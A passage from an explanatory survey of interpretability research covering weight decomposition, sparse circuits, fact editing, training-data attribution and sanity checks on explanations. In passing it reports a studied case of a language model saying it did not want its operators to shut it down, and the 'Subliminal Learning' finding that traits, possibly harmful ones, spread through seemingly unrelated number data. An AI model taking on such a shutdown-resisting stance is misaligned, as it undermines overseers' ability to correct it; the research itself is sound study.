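where Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts the causal importance g of each piece for each token. A piece with g = 1 has to stay, and one with g = 0 should be removable. To test these predictions, the method multiplies each piece by a number m between its g and 1:

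W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

(Δ gets a multiplier too, and always counts as unneeded.) The model should make nearly the same predictions with W′ whichever values of m the test uses. Nobody can check every choice, so training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- Random removal: how much the predictions change when the values of m are random.
- Adversarial removal: how much they change when an optimiser picks the values of m that do the most damage.
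- Importance: the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, for some positive power p, which favours using few pieces per token.
- Frequency: an extra penalty for pieces that many tokens use.
- Leftover: the size of Δ.

The main additions to the random method are the adversarial term and the frequency penalty. The adversarial term helps because, with thousands of pieces, a damaging combination may be so rare that random sampling never finds it. The frequency penalty makes it less likely that a single piece does two unrelated jobs, such as one when its input is positive and another when it is negative.

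### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has 67 million weights in four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to and from activations, into 38,912 pieces. Training left only about 10,000 of these in use, with an average of 205 used at each position in the text.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place and Δ removed. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model itself had the same loss.

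| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces closely reproduce the model, but the few that the method marks as important for each token reproduce it much less accurately. Even so, 8% is respectable for a decomposition of nearly the whole model. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder recovered 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

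Adversarial removal is a harder test because it searches for the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. After 20 search steps, the divergence was 0.83, and the model's text wasn't entirely nonsense. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had collapsed. The model therefore depends heavily on some combinations of these pieces.

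Perfect robustness to removals may be the wrong goal, because a thorough search can add up tiny, accidental effects from thousands of idle pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals people would realistically make. That is sensible for editing, but it leaves unclear whether explanations of single decisions will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

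### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, the model predicted text better with their pieces than with transcoders that used the same number of active parts. This comparison favoured their method because they had trained it to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had learned to match each layer. The advantage disappeared when both had the same training goal, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. Using a language model to judge the texts that activate each part, the researchers found pieces and transcoder parts about equally coherent, once they ignored pieces with very low importance.

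The methods differed most clearly as the decompositions grew. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, as broad features split into narrower ones. However, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available grew eightfold. Splitting a piece into specialised copies doesn't help under the removal test, because random or adversarial removal may leave several copies on at once, and their combined output would be too large.

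The method also works on attention, which transcoders leave out. In the second layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights direct attention to recent tokens. (Queries and keys are the numbers that determine how much one token attends to another.) Both pieces span several heads, and removing their interaction destroys the attention to recent tokens in every head that had it. Someone studying one head at a time would see only part of this mechanism.

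### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her", and drew an attribution graph of it. Six pieces, forming two pathways, were enough when they removed all the others at once. One pathway carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost", where it raises the score for "her". The other detects that "lost" is a verb and makes pronouns like "her" more likely.

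The six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. They even work for "The lady lost". But when an adversarial search chose other pieces to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces produce the right word but don't suppress the pathways that favour other words, much as the five weights for 3 and 1 left out the one that keeps neuron A off.

A search that included adversarial removal kept 150 pieces, and with these the probability of "her" under such removal was 0.443. This larger set is more faithful but much harder to read, and the researchers didn't try to explain all 150 pieces. For "The prince lost", the same search found 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main pieces from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They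 suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something overrides that default.

### Editing a piece by hand

A rank-one piece is easy to edit because it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever to colons elsewhere. They replaced the output direction of one of these pieces with the direction that raises the score for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

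They compared this with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 examples, LoRA did less damage than the hand edit to the text around emoticons, but more to text in general. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both. They also chose the task because the model had pieces devoted to it. So the edit shows that a person can change a network predictably through its pieces, but not that this is the best way to do it.

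### Decomposing part of a model

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and most questions concern only some of its behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that covers only chosen inputs and leaves everything else to the leftover Δ. Δ stays fully on for ordinary text, but it can be adversarially removed on the chosen inputs, so the pieces have to account for the model's behaviour there without it.

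They applied this to the same four-layer model to find the pieces it uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model with only those pieces predicted CSS fairly well, with a divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the reduced model tended to predict a single word, such as "the" in English.

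Vigouroux and Sharkey made their most precise edit in a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had learned both abbreviations. They picked two pairs of pieces that each seemed specific to one of these lines, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed. The training process had never optimised for swaps, so this is good evidence that the pieces reflect the model's own mechanism. However, short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the method might miss a mechanism if another one can do the same job.

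In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues proposed a more efficient alternative in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros, so each unit between the two reads from and writes to only a few places. They report that this needs less than 1% of the data that rival methods use, and they tried it on one matrix of a model with 27 billion weights. In their tests on single matrices, the original adversarial method didn't match the model closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they compared against a modified version. But they tested their circuits only by removing all the selected units or all the others, not other combinations.

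### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily distribute its computation across many others.

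"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studied models trained with most of their weights set to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, it searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

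One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, each a neuron or a single channel, and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

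Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising error is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples it came from.

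Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the level of the strongest models. To study an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second, similar test had a weaker effect.

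Even in sparse models, most individual weights have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another group's. Both percentages are far higher than in ordinary models.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to test whether knowing which weights store a fact helps in choosing which weights to edit to change it. To locate a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, they scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back "Seattle". Separately, they edited one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and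 measured how well each edit worked.

Where tracing located a fact was almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. The choice of layer by itself explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. On average, edits to the sixth layer worked 99% as well as they could, even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble the tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results and the edits' success did become related, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing.

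The ten-weight network shows how this can happen. Reversing the signs of the weights in any one of its three rank-one pieces makes it wrongly pick the first number for 3 and 1. The pieces have different functions, but each edit works because it only has to override the answer at some point in the computation.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part was responsible for the original behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful than simple edits to random heads did. But with optimised edits, 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five were each as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads. The same doubt applies to the emoticon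 edit, because it made a piece write "o" almost directly into the output, and other pieces that respond to emoticons might have worked equally well.

Location may matter more when an edit has to remove knowledge rather than change one answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Choosing weights by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model. When the researchers instead edited the MLP layers that look up the athlete's sport, before later layers turn it into an answer, the old answer was less likely to come back when they asked a multiple-choice question or retrained the model on some of the original facts.

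Another difficulty is that the circuit for a task can move during further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the parts of a 7-billion-weight model that belonged to its arithmetic circuit. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but no better than fine-tuning the same number of random parts. For removing knowledge of biology, which depends more on MLP layers, fine-tuning the located parts worked slightly better than fine-tuning random ones (forgetting scores of 0.736 and 0.716). Attention circuits moved much more during training than MLP circuits did. Accuracy improved substantially when Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model, found the arithmetic circuit in the result, and then started again, training only those parts.

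## Which training examples is a decision due to?

A network's weights come from its training data, so people can also trace a decision back to training examples. An example's leave-one-out effect is how much the output would have differed if the network had been trained the same way without that example. This might matter to a publisher who wants payment for a book, or to a developer trying to find where a model learned a false claim.

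Measuring exactly how each training example affects a decision means retraining the network once for every example. Language models learn from billions of documents, so researchers look for ways to estimate these effects with little or no retraining.

### A line with one weight

Nobody trained the hand-set ten-weight network, so this question needs another small example. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The slope w is the only weight. The slope that minimises the squared errors is

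w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64

Without the last point, the slope is 5/5 = 1. At x = 4 the line predicts 6.57 with the point and 4 without it, so the point's leave-one-out effect on that prediction is 2.57.

An influence function estimates such effects from the fitted model alone. Statisticians had used the technique for decades when Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. Instead of removing an example z, we make it count slightly more or less, by an amount ε, so that training minimises

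(1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss on one example. At the best θ, the gradient of this expression is zero. If ε changes a little, θ has to move so that the gradient stays zero, and differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. The effect on the loss for some test case is then

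change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A training example has a large influence on a test case if their gradients point in similar or opposite directions and few other training examples constrain the weights along that direction.

For the line, we take L to be half the squared error. The line misses (3, 6) by 1.07, so the gradient of that point's loss is −3 × 1.07 = −3.21. The curvature nH is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Removing the point should therefore change the slope by about −3.21/14 = −0.23.

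| Point removed | Real slope | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| (2, 2) | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The last estimate is poor because removing the last point is a large change. If that point counts v times as much as each of the others, the slope is (5 + 18v)/(5 + 9v). Near v = 1, the slope changes by 0.23 per unit of v, and the influence function uses that rate all the way down to v = 0. But the actual rate rises to 1.8 at v = 0, because the last point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature. The estimate divides by 14 when it should divide by the remaining 5. If the point were one of thousands, the difference between the two divisors would hardly matter.

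Leave-one-out effects can be misleading when examples repeat. If the data contained (3, 6) twice, the slope would be 1.78. Removing one copy would lower it by only 0.14, to 1.64, but removing both would lower it by 0.78, to 1. Similarly, a model's recall of a fact that appears in thousands of documents may not depend on any one of them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy among the factors that make attribution methods for language models perform worse.

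### Estimates for large networks

For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by calculating only its effect on the vectors they needed. To test their estimates, they retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits without each of the 500 most influential images, one at a time. The predicted changes closely matched the real ones. One training image of a 7 made a related model less confident that another image was a 7, which a search for similar images would not have shown.

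Roger Grosse and colleagues extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature separately using two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion.

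Datamodels use retraining instead, but on random subsets of the data and not one example at a time. Researchers train a network on each subset S, record its output on the test case, and fit a linear formula:

output ≈ b + the sum of τᵢ over the examples i in S

The coefficient τᵢ is the example's score. This is the method LIME uses for inputs, with training examples in place of words or pixels, and it is very expensive because every data point for the fit is a whole training run. TRAK makes it cheaper by treating the trained network as linear in its weights. It compresses each example's gradient into a short list of numbers φ by random projection, and the scores then have a closed form:

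score of example i = φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

Φ holds the compressed gradients of all the examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives the right answer for example i. An example that the network gets right with near certainty has a score close to zero. Researchers average the result over several models.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tunes one copy of the model to make a given output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

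### Following the training run

All the examples act on the network through the steps of training, so another approach is to keep accounts at each step. TracIn adds up, over the course of training,

learning rate × ∇L(z) · ∇L(test)

This approximates how much each step on z lowered the loss on the test case. For the line, we can start from a slope of 0 and take three steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, each point moves the slope by 0.05 × x(y − wx).

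| Step | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 6) | Slope after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 1.150 |
| 2 | −0.008 | −0.030 | 0.383 | 1.495 |
| 3 | −0.025 | −0.099 | 0.227 | 1.599 |
| Total | 0.018 | 0.071 | 1.510 | |

The totals add up to the slope, and the last point gets nearly all the credit. But three steps without that point give a slope of 0.58, not the 0.09 left after subtracting its total of 1.51. The other two points would have moved the slope much further if the last one had not already raised it. The totals also keep changing after the slope has settled at 1.64. Each further step adds 0.16 to the last point's total and takes 0.16 from the other two combined.

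A more careful method also tracks how later steps affect earlier changes. Here each step shrinks any earlier change in the slope to 30% of its size. By the end, the last point's three contributions are therefore only 0.08, 0.11 and 0.23, which add up to 0.42. This total is the exact rate at which the final slope changes as the point is given more weight in training.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate this rate for whole networks by differentiating backwards through every step of training. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so they save a few and recompute the rest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the algorithm for this, which needs storage that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even an exact rate only approximates the effect of removing an example. For the line, it predicts a slope of 1.18 without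 the last point, but the actual slope is 0.58.

The methods have very different costs, shown here for N training examples and n outputs to explain.

| Method | Main computation |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | N training runs |
| Datamodels | Many training runs on random subsets, shared by all outputs |
| TRAK | k(N + n) gradients, from k models |
| TracIn | k(N + n) gradients, from k saved points in one run |
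| EK-FAC | One fit of the curvature, then about N + n gradients |
| MAGIC | n backward passes through training, each costing 3 to 5 training runs |

Of the accurate options, MAGIC needs the least compute for a single output, but it needs a great deal for thousands. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by measuring weighted sums of outputs, each of which can be handled in one backward pass.

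### A network as a sum over its examples

The table of steps for the line is a small case of a general theorem. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that if the steps are infinitely small, the output of any model trained by gradient descent is

y(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

with one term for each training example. The path kernel K measures how similarly the model's outputs for x and xᵢ respond to changes in the weights, added up over training:

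K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The coefficient aᵢ is an average of how strongly the loss on example i pushed that example's output up or down, and b is the output before training. For the line, K is x times xᵢ times the length of training.

A kernel machine is an older kind of model that stores its training examples and compares each new input with them. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a "superposition of the training examples" and that knowing this makes networks much more interpretable. He also concludes that deep learning may not discover new representations of data after all.

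The comparison with ordinary kernel machines is looser than the title suggests because, as Domingos acknowledges, the coefficients depend on the input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient for each stored example. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, also found that the training steps people use in practice are too large for the theorem to be accurate. They derived a version that is exact for steps of that size and computed it for small image classifiers.

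Even an exact version doesn't by itself explain a decision. It has a term for every training example, and calculating each one requires the whole network's gradients throughout training. A large K means that two inputs affected the weights in similar ways, but we can't tell from it what the inputs have in common. The network that adds modulo 113 has such a sum too, and nobody could work out the angles or the trigonometry from it. The sum isn't evidence against those learned features either, because they are in the network however we write its output. The terms also don't predict what would happen if an example were left out of training, as the line shows.

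### Do the estimates match retraining?

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove random sets of examples S₁, S₂ and so on, often 1% of the data each time, and retrain the network without each set. Each method predicts the new output f by adding up its scores for the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

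LDS = ρ( [f̂(S₁), …, f̂(Sₘ)], [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)] )

A score of 1 means the method put all the results in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance. The size of the predictions doesn't affect the score. If we removed each of the line's three points in turn, the influence estimates would score 1, even though the largest effect is 2.8 times the estimate.

Classical influence functions assume that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is normally true of deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining and found that the two often disagreed.

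In reply, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that retraining is the wrong thing to compare the estimates with. Three differences account for most of the mismatch. Retraining starts from scratch, while an influence function describes a small adjustment to the final weights. Practical versions of influence functions also include a damping term, which keeps the weights near their current values. And if training stopped early, retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer.

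Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target. They adjust the trained network to do worse on one example, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch and 0.99 with this target. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.76.

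This is a good defence of using influence functions to find mislabelled examples, because the developer only needs to know which examples the trained network depends on. It doesn't help the publisher, who wants to know what the model would have been like if it hadn't been trained on the book.

Chance is a further obstacle. Two training runs on the same data give different networks if the starting weights or the order of the examples differ. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average error of any prediction f̂ into two parts:

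average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f

The variance doesn't come from the data, so no attribution method can reduce it. MAGIC instead fixes every random choice, which removes the variance and changes the question to what this particular run would have produced with different data. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a small image classifier, where the best earlier methods had about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it had 0.97 and the others were no better than chance. Its scores fell as more data was removed, as expected from a linear approximation.

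In 2026, Chen and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.39 for 500 outputs of a small fine-tuned language model, using only 50 backward passes. This was better than other ways of using the same number of passes, but far below the 0.995 that MAGIC achieved with a pass for each output. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step using past gradients. Accounting for this rescaling raised the rank correlation with real effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one experiment on GPT-2. Larger learning rates and longer runs still made the estimates worse.

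In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on training from scratch. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic problems until the models could solve a kind of two-step problem that the training data didn't include. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping them stopped the overflow, but the LDS was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99.

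Even accurate rankings applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks of text were at most 0.09. So a passage that mattered to one model may not matter to another trained with the same recipe.

Patterns across whole types of data did repeat. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. Their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. Some of that effect may come from the worked examples having the same format as the test. Adding up the small individual effects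 would not have revealed how much the model's performance depended on the worked examples as a group.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models often correspond only weakly to the actual effects of deleting or reweighting data. Different methods can also credit different people, which matters in disputes over payment. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

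### What influential documents contain

Grosse and colleagues studied which training sequences most influenced several models' answers. In a model with 810 million weights, these sequences often shared words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-weight model, they more often shared its theme. When the model said that it didn't want its operators to shut it down, for example, the influential sequences included stories about survival. English text also influenced answers in other languages much more in the larger models. But even in the largest model, a sequence's influence nearly vanished if it mentioned the same two things in the opposite order.

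They also found that influence was spread over many training sequences. Some sequences had much more influence than others, but the answers they studied didn't seem to come from memorising a handful of documents. An accurate attribution for a typical answer may therefore be a very long list of sequences, each with a small influence.

These observations depend on people judging whether a document looks relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set up a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. If only the first model got a test sentence right, the removed sentences had presumably taught it the pattern or fact, and an influence method should find them.

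The methods did so on average, but results varied widely between cases. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right pattern. For reflexives like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. Many of the high-scoring sentences without the right pattern were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

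Facts were harder to trace to training examples. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." This could mean that the method is wrong, or it could be a correct description of how such models learn. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two parts, accuracy on these facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model may often guess the answer from how common a name is, or from related facts.

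The choice of output matters when tracing a decision to training examples, as it does when tracing it to inputs. Influence on the loss for a whole sentence includes influence on its grammar and general topic. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore subtracted the score for a wrong version of the sentence, which made a large difference for reflexives. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead measures influence on a chosen behaviour of the model.

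### Matching text is a different question

A much faster way to connect an answer with training data is to search the data for the same words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open language models. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes a few seconds.

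Finding a phrase from a model's answer in a training document is useful for checking a claim or noticing that the model has copied something. But the match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and the tool's developers warn against reading it that way. The model might have produced the same phrase without that document, and documents with no words in common might have mattered more. Lee and colleagues call such matching "corroborative" and distinguish it from "contributive" attribution, which estimates what would happen if the training data were different.

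The passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence a model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues compared keyword search with TrackStar, an influence method, on a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact. But when they trained the model a little more on the passages each method had found, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more.

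### Influence with no visible content

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, gives evidence that training examples can influence a decision even when their content seems unrelated to it. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the sequences. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

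The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two networks start from the same weights, a small enough step of training one to imitate the other's outputs can't move it further from the other's behaviour, whatever inputs are used. In terms of the path kernel, numbers and questions about animals can have related gradients in one network and unrelated gradients in another.

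Searching the text for owls would find nothing. An influence method could in principle give the number sequences high scores, because it works from gradients rather than words, but a person checking those scores might dismiss them as errors because the sequences look irrelevant. The effect showed up when models trained on the owl-loving model's numbers were compared with models trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction.

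## How can a false explanation be detected?

Explanations of networks need controls, as the owl experiment did, because an explanation can make sense to a person and fit the data but still be false. Disagreement between methods isn't enough to identify the false ones.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers so many spots that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

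The paper's smallest example is a copy of BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for the number of comparisons should remove those correlations. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, also did better than chance on the random network. This result is harder to dismiss because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to use the activations that a word like "terrible" produces.

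The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null hypothesis, which here is that a network without the learned mechanism would have done just as well. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

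With 100 randomised copies, this test changed several conclusions. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not reliably beat probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. Here the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the numbers that first represent each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training those layers had helped, but much of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

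The trained BERT contains information about sentiment. The test shows only that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the later layers computed that information. What to randomise therefore depends on the claim being tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating an analysis with different data, random seeds and settings, and reporting how much the explanation varies. This takes little compute for most methods, because researchers can reuse stored activations.

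### Pictures and features from random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already applied this kind of control to saliency maps, which show input attributions as pictures. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values, one block of layers at a time, working back from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage.

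Maps of the plain gradient changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map of a bird no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

Once the top layers were random, the signed scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input had almost no correlation with the originals. But both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the bird was still visible, and someone checking by eye might have noticed nothing wrong. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet their integrated gradients for a handwritten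 0 still highlighted the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of this control depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for a random network looked different. So failing the control shows that a method is uninformative in the setting tested, but the method may still be informative in others.

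Sparse autoencoders can also give good-looking results on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked tokens really activated the feature.

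In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the same token no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The high scores may reflect how easy the features were to describe, since features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, but the scores did not reflect this. The test in which Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions distinguished passages from random text is open to the same doubt. Their harder test, which repaired damage to the model's predictions, is less open to it because a random network has no good predictions to damage.

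### A chip with a known design

Another kind of control is to test a method on a system that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The researchers could record or remove any of its 3,510 transistors while the chip loaded the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

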